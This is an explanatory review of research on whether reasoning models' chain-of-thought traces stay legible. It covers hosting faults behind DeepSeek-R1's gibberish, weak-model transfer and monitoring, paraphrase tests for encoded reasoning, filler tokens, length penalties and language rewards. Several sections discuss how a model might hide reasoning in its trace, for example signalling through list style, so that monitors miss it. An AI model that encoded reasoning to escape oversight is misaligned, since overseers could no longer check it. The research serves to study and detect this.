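A readability score for DeepSeek-R1 turned out to depend on which company was running the model. In October 2025, a researcher who posts as Jozdien gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without the usual answer choices. R1 attempted each question three times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the traces, with higher scores meaning less readable text. The average was 4.3, and a fifth of the traces scored 7 or more. One chemistry trace included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". People often cited the result in online arguments about readability, where much of the other evidence came from OpenAI's models.

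R1's weights are public, but most researchers rent access to a copy. Jozdien used OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several companies that host the model, and all the requests went to Targon. Nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot and found even its long traces fluent, suspected that the host was causing the gibberish. Jozdien had considered this, but the hosts that returned readable traces seemed to be the ones that advertised a quantized model, whose weights are rounded to save memory. This suggested that the gibberish came from the more faithful copies.

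For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's code with a different host. By then only Azure and Novita offered R1 through OpenRouter. Azure often returned no final answer, apparently because the trace had used up the available space, so nostalgebraist used only Novita.

| | Targon (first run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79% | 33% |
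| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jozdien originally put the share of very unreadable traces higher, at 29.4%, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from any of the shared data.

No Novita trace scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were not gibberish. GPT-4o gave one a 5 partly because its notation might confuse readers unfamiliar with SMILES, a way of writing molecules as strings of letters and symbols. It cited the convoluted naming of a compound in another, and repetition in the third. A chemist could probably follow all three, so GPT-4o was treating difficulty and tedium as poor readability. A third of Novita's traces scored 3 or more, but nostalgebraist took a quick look and found none that was meaningfully unreadable, so a score of 3 is weak evidence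 that anything is wrong.

As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts had rounded the weights to the same 8-bit format, so rounding alone doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek itself no longer offered R1, so there was no official copy to compare against. But the accuracy figures suggest that Targon's copy was the faulty one. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, its copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Novita's copy was wrong only 29% of the time overall, so these questions were harder, and their difficulty may have contributed to the gibberish.

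Of the 60 least readable traces from Targon, 42 ended in a wrong answer. If Emmons and colleagues had applied their filter to this run, they would have discarded most of these traces.

### How a faulty server produces gibberish

An error in a host's arithmetic or token sampling can insert a token the model would almost never have chosen. Later errors can then build on the first, as they can when researchers block a model from using a language.

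Longer texts are more likely to contain errors from a hosting fault. If a fault inserts one bad token in every 1,000 on average, a 100-token answer has a 90% chance of containing none, while a 5,000-token trace has less than a 1% chance. A hosting fault that affects everything the model writes can therefore look like a problem with its reasoning.

Companies that run their own models have such faults too. Anthropic's Claude models had three in August and September 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One was a misconfiguration on some servers that caused errors during token generation, and another was a compiler bug that affected the step that shortlists the most probable tokens. Some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports, and Anthropic's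 internal checks did not catch the problems right away.

Many companies host open models, and each can make its own mistakes. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 companies that offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in late 2025 on the platform they studied. Copies with the same name differed in speed, how much text they could handle and how they reported errors, though the study did not compare the quality of their answers. Moonshot AI publishes a tool for checking whether other companies run its Kimi K2 model properly. It mainly checks how the model calls external programs, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* advises anyone testing the model on other tasks to use the recommended settings.

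A researcher can often tell a bad deployment from language drift. Drift comes from training, which changes the weights, so it should appear on every host that runs them correctly, and it should favour particular words, as it does in o3. The nonsense from bad R1 hosts looks more like tokens picked at random, and nostalgebraist has seen it in final answers as well as traces. Sampling settings can make the two harder to tell apart, since Jozdien found that R1 produced unreadable traces less often at a low temperature.

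### What Jozdien conceded and what still stands

Jozdien called the rerun "pretty convincing" and agreed that faulty hosts had contaminated the results, which left some of the paper's claims without good evidence. Jozdien wrote that the paper should have tested how well each host's copy performed instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. Other readers also pointed out that the grader gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jozdien agreed but thought this was a smaller problem than the hosting. In hindsight, Jozdien would have published some of the results as a blog post.

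Jozdien still defends part of the work. Jozdien thinks the results for Alibaba's Qwen models probably depend less on the host, but isn't confident of this. Jozdien also doubts that the wrong answers prove much, because unreadable text could help a model and still be worse than clear text. In a further test of 100 questions with 100 attempts at each, readability and correctness had very little overall correlation, although on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with readability. Nostalgebraist replied that the claim was only that the gibberish was worse than readable reasoning would have been, and that the idea that it was worse than no reasoning at all was an untested hunch. Jozdien also thinks that Schoen's claims about readability hold up without the paper.

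The rerun covered only R1. In the original study, R1-Zero scored 4.59, barely above R1, and QwQ scored 3.78. A hosting fault could have raised these scores too, so the R1-Zero score adds little evidence beyond DeepSeek's own remark about the model's poor readability.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another researcher's similar trouble reproducing R1's unreadable traces. Different judges gave inconsistent scores, and the researcher suspected that Chinese words raised the illegibility scores even where they made sense. The researcher considers judges useful as a first filter, but perhaps not precise enough to settle whether unreadable text helps the model reason.

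### Giving the trace to a weaker model

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Dani Roytburg, Shreya Sridhar and Daphne Ippolito of Carnegie Mellon University show a weak model part of a stronger model's trace and check whether it can then solve the problem. This measures readability without asking for an opinion. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and graduate-level science questions.

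They cut each trace at many points, from the first few sentences to the whole text. Two small models that had not been trained to reason, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, continued from each cut for up to 1,024 tokens. The main score, called first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' accuracy averaged over all the cuts. For example, if a weak model's accuracy is 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% after seeing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a trace, the trace scores 69%. If the trace skips steps and reveals the answer only at the end, the accuracies might be 25%, 25%, 30% and 95%, for a score of 44%. A second score measures how evenly the help is spread through the trace, because a trace that gave away the answer in its first line would get a high first-order score.

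| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer (1 = most useful) | Rank for brevity (1 = shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
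| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models write some of the least useful traces. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer, which barely changes when they control for length. The model-level rankings support this conclusion less strongly. GPT-OSS-120B fits the pattern, but Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tie for third in accuracy and rank first and third for transfer. The rank correlation across the 12 rows is only about −0.17, and it becomes slightly positive without the two GPT-OSS models. The apparent tradeoff between accuracy and transfer may mostly reflect how OpenAI trained those two models.

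Trace length correlates more strongly with transfer, at +0.68. Gemma-3-12B had the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. The ranking doesn't depend much on which weak model reads the traces, or on whether the trace has already mentioned the answer. But the 12 models differ in data, size and training, so the comparison can't show whether outcome rewards made any of their traces less readable.

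Transfer also predicts how well weak models can check a trace, at least in mathematics. The researchers asked weak models, acting as monitors, to judge whether traces were correct. The wrong traces were either natural failures or traces in which a larger model had inserted an error. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) closely followed the transfer score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. The monitor did badly on GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors, with a combined score for precision and recall of 0.47, against 0.63 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. On the science questions, the link disappeared or reversed once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a weak model can recheck arithmetic but can't work out scientific facts it never learned.

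### The same model with different readers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate traces for questions about which events overlapped in time. Each person saw five examples of one kind: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, short summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or correct step-by-step solutions generated by a program. People rated how well they could follow each step without confusion, giving the raw traces 3.46 out of 5, the summaries 4.54 and the program's solutions 4.84. They also rated the raw traces the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 against 2.87 for the summaries.

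Yet when the researchers trained four small models on each kind of trace, R1's raw traces gave the best accuracy in three of them, and the program's solutions did worse than the summaries and explanations. This agrees with R1's high rank for transfer. Small models seem to benefit from long, repetitive traces that people find tiring.

| Reader | How DeepSeek-R1's traces did | What can lower the score apart from strange wording |
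|---|---|---|
| Gemini judge (Emmons and colleagues) | 98–99% of the maximum, right answers only | Circular reasoning, a change of language |
| GPT-4o judge (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*) | 2.3 or 4.3, depending on the host | Technical notation, repetition, a faulty host |
| Weaker models (Roytburg and colleagues) | Third of 12 | Brevity, skipped steps |
| People (Bhambri and colleagues) | Lowest of four kinds of text | Length, backtracking |

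None of these studies gave the same traces to all three kinds of reader, and the questions ranged from simple facts about dates to graduate chemistry, so some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. The choice of reader would still matter to a developer tracking readability during training. If a length penalty shortened traces but left their grammar intact, people would probably find them easier to read, a judge might rate them the same, and weaker models would probably get less help from them.

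## Experiments that shorten, rewrite or remove reasoning text

A readability score measures how hard a trace is to follow, but not whether the model needs the hard parts. To find out, researchers change the text and check whether the model still reaches the right answer. They paraphrase, delete or scramble the reasoning, or make the model write less of it.

Editing reasoning text, like blocking a language, can lower accuracy just by making the text unfamiliar to the model, so a drop doesn't prove that the removed text held any reasoning. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model probably didn't need what the edit removed.

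### Training on paraphrased traces

A trace could carry hidden reasoning even if it reads normally. For example, a model might use a numbered list when an intermediate result is even and bullet points when it is odd, then refer to the list style later to tell which it was. Researchers call this encoded reasoning. Paraphrasing the trace should remove the hidden information but keep the ordinary meaning. Two groups, Lanham et al. and Roger and Greenblatt, ran early paraphrase tests in 2023.

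The most direct test would paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it and have the model continue from the paraphrase. Fabien Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025) describes an informal attempt to do this at Anthropic, which seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, even without paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by 7%.

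For the main experiment, Roger instead retrained the model so that it would be familiar with the paraphrased style. Roger had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached the right answers to mathematics problems. One copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model then learned to imitate the original traces, and another learned to imitate the paraphrases. If the exact wording had carried hidden steps, the paraphrased arguments would have had gaps in them, and the second copy should have done worse. The two copies' scores on 1,500 test questions were very close.

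In the comments, Roger estimates that encoded reasoning contributes at most roughly 7 percentage points, or five times the gap between the two copies, if the paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of the links between style and later reasoning. The whole trace contributes more than 50 points, since a copy trained to answer with an empty trace scored that much lower. The limit depends heavily on the gap, which was only slightly larger than the sampling error of about one point. Roger would be very concerned by a gap of 5 points on a newer model.

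The published examples show that the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning too. In one trace, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then decides to double-check, but the paraphrase replaces that decision with "This is wrong." Traces from the copy trained on the paraphrases contain similar false alarms, yet its accuracy held up. So at least some of the commentary in a trace, even in plain English, seems to have little effect on the answer.

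Paraphrasing doesn't necessarily destroy a code. If the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, the new model could learn to use the bullets as the signal instead. Roger sampled the paraphrases with some randomness to make this harder. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) still classes Roger's method as unable to detect codes designed to survive paraphrasing. Another commenter pointed out that hidden reasoning is most likely where training penalises length, and Roger confirmed that these traces came from a model with a generous token allowance.

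Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with 11,000 mathematics traces and a paraphraser that copied fewer long passages unchanged. The two copies performed very similarly on the 2025 AIME. Anthropic got a similar result in April on Claude Mythos Preview, with 9,000 traces and an internal mathematics test. Both tests used traces from versions of the models that had completed most of their reinforcement learning. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information these models use in their mathematical reasoning, but cautions that Mythos Preview may still leave out things a monitor would want to know.

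All three models already wrote in ordinary English. The experiments are good evidence against extensive hidden encoding in readable mathematical reasoning, but they don't show whether a phrase like o3's "vantage illusions" helps the model reach its answer. Testing that would require running Roger's procedure on o3's traces, and the paraphraser would have to guess what the phrase meant. Claude Mythos 5 would also be harder to test than its predecessors, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret".

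### Deleting, cutting and scrambling

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their traces, edited the traces, and then forced the models to answer immediately. Replacing the trace with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the harder 2024 AIME, it lowered the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, by 82 points.

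Cutting the trace short had a more gradual effect. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME.

| Share of the trace kept | Accuracy | Problems where the kept part already states the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The two columns rise together, so the model mostly succeeded where it could copy an answer it had already written. Truncation is therefore a poor way to test whether a particular passage helped. A long block of gibberish just before the answer would look essential, because cutting the trace before the block would also remove the answer.

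Shuffling the sentences of a trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or test. Shuffling the individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as deleting the trace. Accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 33% on MATH-500, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the token-shuffled traces.

He and colleagues made all these edits after the model had finished reasoning, so they tested only what it needed to read off a final answer. A shuffled trace still contains the sentence that states the answer, though the order of the sentences may have mattered a great deal while the model was working the problem out. For the same reason, deleting every "marinade" from a finished trace would be a weak test of whether the word helped the model reason.

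For some tasks, researchers can calculate how well a model can do without its trace, which makes a drop in accuracy easier to interpret. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps for each token. To do more, it has to use its trace as working memory. He et al. used a puzzle that needs many such steps. An object starts in one of 60 orientations, and the model has to name its final orientation after a list of rotations. If the list is long enough, a model that can't use intermediate results does no better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60 (1.7%).

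Small models trained from scratch on an abstract version of the puzzle behaved as the theory predicts. They solved lists of every length up to 128 rotations with their traces, but scored 1.5% to 1.9% with the traces erased. After further training by reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer, models scored 71% to 80% on lists of 32 with their traces and under 2% without them. Qwen3-32B, given the puzzle in words, scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight with its trace, but no Qwen3 model scored above 3% without its trace. Lists of four and eight may be too short for the theory to rule out a better score without the trace, so some of Qwen's loss could come from the unfamiliar format.

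The theory requires the trace to carry information, but not to be readable by people. A list of orientations in private symbols would help the model as much as one in English. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that reasoning text helps models solve hard problems, but they provide no evidence that the text must be readable to help.

### Filler and corrupted steps

Meaningless text could still help by letting the model do more computation before it answers, as several of 1a3orn's commenters suggested. Researchers test this by telling a model not to reason in writing, then inserting filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

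Filler helps somewhat on some tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numerical facts and add them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and a count to fifty raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice general knowledge and science questions. Smaller models tended to gain more, but too many padding tokens severely hurt most models' performance.

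The kind of filler also matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested several kinds on Qwen3-235B. All of them helped with a task that involved counting variables, and none helped with an arithmetic task on which the model scored almost zero. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. Extra computation alone would not produce such large differences, so the word lists probably interfered with the calculation.

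Filler never matched ordinary reasoning in the Qwen3-235B experiments. A base model that Roger trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering mathematics problems did no better than a model that answered directly. Roger and colleagues explain that filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, such as looking up two facts at once, but doesn't let it use one result to work out the next. Extra computation could explain a small benefit from o3's repeated words, but not how a model gets through a long derivation. Researchers supplied all the filler in these tests, and a model trained with outcome rewards might find more effective filler.

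Researchers have also trained models on traces with damaged content. *Style over Substance* (2025) reports that models distilled from reasoning traces performed about as well even when some patterns in the traces led to wrong answers. These models seem to have learned useful habits, such as how to lay out a solution, from incorrect examples.

Roger also deleted words at random from the training traces, which damaged their grammar. Deleting 5% of the words slightly reduced the resulting model's accuracy, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for original and paraphrased traces, so the deletions probably weren't breaking a hidden code. Roger thinks base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text. Clipped text that a model develops gradually in training may reduce its accuracy much less, because the model gets used to each change.

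### Prompting for five-word notes

*Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompting method that asks a model to think step by step but use at most five words per step. The researchers also gave the model a few solved examples with notes they wrote by hand. Nothing enforced the limit. In one of the paper's illustrations, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. The table slightly condenses the full solution.

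| Full solution | Notes |
|---|---|
| Jason starts with 20 lollipops and has 12 after giving some away. | 20 − x = 12 |
| The number given away is the difference between the two, so this is a subtraction. | |
| 20 − 12 = 8, so Denny received 8 lollipops. | x = 20 − 12 = 8 |

Anyone who knows simple algebra can follow the notes, though they don't include a definition of x, the number of lollipops Denny received. Missing definitions would be much harder on a reader in a longer problem with several unknowns. Xu and colleagues describe the notes as transparent, but they measured accuracy, tokens and speed, not how well people could follow the notes.

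Their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, depend heavily on whether the model saw the examples. Token counts are in brackets.

| Model | Answer only | Full reasoning | Short notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 53.3% | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 64.6% | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 56.9% | 94.8% (278) | 84.4% (76) |
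| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 61.9% | 90.4% (249) | 65.5% (74) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9% | 70.7% (195) | 52.5% (98) |

With examples, the notes used about a fifth of the tokens but led to roughly twice as many wrong answers. Without examples, Claude's notes were barely better than no reasoning. Xu and colleagues suspect that such notes are rare in the models' training data. If so, much of the lost accuracy comes from the unfamiliar style, and training on short notes could recover some of it.

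The cut to 7.6% of the tokens mentioned in the paper's abstract comes from one model, Claude, on one set of sports questions, where its output fell from 189 tokens to 14. Accuracy on that set rose from 93.2% to 97.3%, so the long reasoning there was mostly unnecessary. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) objects that a model could make up for shorter steps by writing more of them, although total tokens fell in every test that Xu and colleagues ran. *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (2025) argues that programming tasks depend more on context and precision than mathematics problems do, so results on word problems may not carry over to programming.

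These notes also arose differently from language drift, because the models were following instructions and copying human shorthand. They show that a model can often solve easy problems without writing full sentences, but not that reinforcement learning would lead it to stop using them.

### Rewarding short traces

A length penalty puts the pressure into training. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives one formula for attempts that reach the right answer, which in simplified form is

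reward = accuracy reward − k × (length − average length) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation cover the correct attempts at the same question, and k depends on how difficult the question is. Wrong answers get no adjustment for length, so a model can't gain by giving short wrong ones. For example, if three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and k is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 816, so the shortest attempt gains 0.12, the middle one is unaffected and the longest loses 0.12. GRPO then makes the shortest attempt more likely. The adjustment is the same whether an attempt is short because it skips a needless check or because it drops every "the".

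*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties that are gentler on long answers or change with the model's current accuracy, as well as rewards for matching a length specified in the prompt. The designs vary because a uniform penalty discourages long reasoning even on questions that need it.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several length penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding a length penalty to the final reward shortened the reasoning by over 56% on average. A fixed penalty for every step severely hurt accuracy on hard tests such as AIME. Spreading a set total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4%, and the paper's own method reached the same accuracy with traces averaging 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. A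 penalty can therefore shorten reasoning considerably without reducing accuracy, but only if it leaves room for long arguments.

Token counts don't show whether a trace has become harder to read. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that reasoning 90% shorter could still reach the right answer. It also checked whether the reasoning had disappeared, by comparing how many responses contained any reasoning before and after training, and what share of the tokens the reasoning took up. A trace could pass that check and still consist entirely of clipped notes.

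The theory of He and colleagues implies a limit on how far such training can go on problems that need many sequential steps. In their experiments on the rotation puzzle, small models trained to write down only some of the intermediate results all stayed at chance, and only a model that recorded every result solved it. A length penalty can't safely remove those results, so it has to shorten the text around them, including the repeated checks and connecting words that help a person follow the argument.

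## Training methods that restore readability, and their cost in accuracy

Editing a finished trace can show whether a model needs its odd wording, but getting readable traces requires changing the training. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-R1 in four steps and published the model's test scores from after each step.

### DeepSeek's four steps

DeepSeek first built the cold-start data from R1-Zero traces, keeping only those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more, using these as examples. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, translated any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. People checked the output, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on it.

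The rewriting also changed the voice of the traces. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek wanted this because users find such reasoning more engaging. But *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may lead to unwarranted trust, since the style mostly reflects the company's editing.

The next step was reinforcement learning with the language-consistency reward:

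language reward = words in the intended language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek adds this share of words in the right language directly to the rest of the reward. A right answer to a mathematics problem earns 1, so a right answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language gets the same total as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the right one. Small lapses have little effect. For example, ten Chinese words in a 200-word English trace lower the reward by 0.05.

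The effect of that 0.05 depends on the other attempts at the question, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, it changes an attempt's advantage by only about 0.12. If all 16 are right and half of them contain the ten Chinese words, the rewards differ only by that 0.05. The standard deviation is then 0.025, so the all-English attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The language reward therefore has the most effect on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, where it interferes least with accuracy. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter test model lost only a little accuracy in coding and about none in mathematics.

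For the third step, DeepSeek sampled answers from the newly trained model and kept the correct ones that passed its readability filters. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which it added about 200,000 on tasks such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned the original base model on all of them instead of continuing with the weights it had just trained, so any odd habit from the first round of reinforcement learning could reach the new model only through samples that passed the filters. The filters would probably have removed a sample with a stray Chinese phrase, but not one that used an English word with a private meaning.

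The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek combined the rewards for right answers and consistent language with scores for helpfulness and safety from two reward models, which are networks trained to grade text. The helpfulness score covered only the summary that R1 writes after its trace, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The safety score covered the trace as well.

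| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start data | After first reinforcement learning | After filtered data | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Chinese national olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
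| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

The model that had only imitated the cold-start data was 19 points behind R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Later training more than made up the loss. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on four of these six tests, so a set of readability remedies need not lower accuracy overall. But R1 remained 4 points behind in graduate-level science and 9 points behind on the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek also changed the mix of training questions, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the readability steps on accuracy.

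R1 also depended on R1-Zero for training data, and training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for R1 itself. The remedies only partly worked, since Li and colleagues still found that R1 switched languages on 27% of their Chinese questions.

### Reasoning in the user's language

Mistral trained Magistral to reason in the user's language, because a user who asks a question in Thai gains little from a trace in English. During training, Mistral stripped formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, then ran a language classifier on each. If all three were in the same language, the attempt earned an extra reward of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a right answer. The paper *Magistral* reports that the model then rarely switched languages and could reason in languages outside the six into which Mistral had translated its problems. Mistral tested the model on translated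 versions of the 2024 AIME, with all the reasoning in the language of the question.

| Language | Accuracy | Points below English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.6% | – |
| Spanish | 69.3% | 4.3 |
| French | 68.5% | 5.1 |
| German | 66.8% | 6.8 |
| Italian | 66.7% | 6.9 |
| Russian | 65.0% | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 63.7% | 9.9 |

The gaps are one to three of the test's 30 problems. Mistral thinks the language constraint may be responsible, but it also reports that the starting model lost about as much accuracy outside English, which would suggest the reward added little to a weakness the model already had. A version of Magistral trained without the language reward would settle the question, but Mistral doesn't report one.

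Forcing the language with a prompt lowers accuracy more. *When Models Reason in Your Language* began each trace with a sentence, in the chosen language, saying that the model would think in that language. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this raised the share of AIME traces in the requested language from 46% to 98%, averaged over 11 languages, but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. On grade-school problems, the same model's accuracy did not fall (70% before, 72% after). The loss seems to occur on long, hard reasoning, which the model was trained to do almost entirely in English and Chinese.

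Reinforcement learning could give models the missing practice at reasoning in other languages, but outcome rewards alone don't. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained with outcome rewards on Chinese or German problems never kept to those languages, and requiring them to do so significantly reduced their performance. A model trained by imitation on Chinese data stayed in Chinese 99.7% of the time but was worse at problems in other languages.

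Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, report almost the opposite. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to reason in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Any response with a formatting error or a second language gets −1. Otherwise the reward is

accuracy × (1 + overlap)

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and the overlap is a judge model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how far the intermediate results match those in a correct English solution by the same model. Before training, the smaller model kept to the question's language in only 6% of its responses to questions in these five languages. Afterwards both models did so almost every time, and their accuracy improved. However, Zhang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 correct solutions in the five languages, and they selected problems that the models sometimes solved. The results therefore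 show that a model can become more accurate while it changes language, but not how much the language constraint itself lowers accuracy.

The cleanest estimate of the loss in accuracy comes from *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), which trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages. For each model and language, one version earned extra reward for reasoning in English and another for reasoning in the language of the question, with everything else the same. In the second group, 95% of responses used the language of the question. Reasoning in English was more accurate by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model. The gap was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German, and it reached double digits for one small Gemma model on easy mathematics problems in several languages.

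These averages leave out the hardest cases, because Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in a language only if the model already used it in at least 2.5% of its traces before this training. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained, Chinese was the only non-English language that qualified.

Developers differ widely in how much weight they give to language. The table excludes formatting points and counts a trace as in the other language only if the entire trace is in that language.

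| Method | Right answer, intended language | Right answer, other language | Wrong answer, intended language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Magistral | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Dobler and colleagues | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a correct solution in the wrong language scores lower than an incorrect one in the right language. Magistral's scheme barely penalises a correct solution for being in the wrong language.

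Rewarding a model for reasoning in a language doesn't work, whatever the reward's weight, if the model can't write that language fluently. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason in Japanese. The ordinary version was trained on a small set of Japanese reasoning examples and rewarded for using Japanese, yet after 15,000 steps only 6 of 192 traces contained any, all in response to prompts that asked for it. The other version, which was first pretrained further on Japanese text, reasoned in Japanese within a few hundred steps and eventually did so on every test, even when the question was in English. Jinnai found it competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests but behind them on Japanese versions of science and mathematics tests. It also did worse than its Japanese-pretrained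 starting model on three tests of moral and cultural judgement, probably because its later training was mostly on mathematics and code.

Jinnai's model also picked up a habit of starting traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve this type of problem. The question opened 643 of 758 traces (85%), including every AIME trace and almost every GPQA trace, but only 31% of the traces for one set of programming problems. Jinnai takes this difference as a sign that the mathematics and science training had reinforced the habit. The question is in Japanese, so it fully satisfies a language reward despite being irrelevant to the problem. The habit resembles the vestigial text that other researchers have found, and it shows that a reward for the right language does little to control the rest of the wording.

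*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of reasoning per language. The version that reasoned in the user's language was still less accurate than the one that reasoned in English. Replacing a block of its middle layers with the English version's narrowed the gap, and the trace stayed in the user's language. This suggests that some of the accuracy depends on reasoning skills that transfer between languages, so reasoning in French or Swahili may not always reduce accuracy as much as it does now.

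### Solutions a small checker can follow

Language rewards don't make an argument easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward checkability by training a strong model to solve grade-school math problems in steps that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*).

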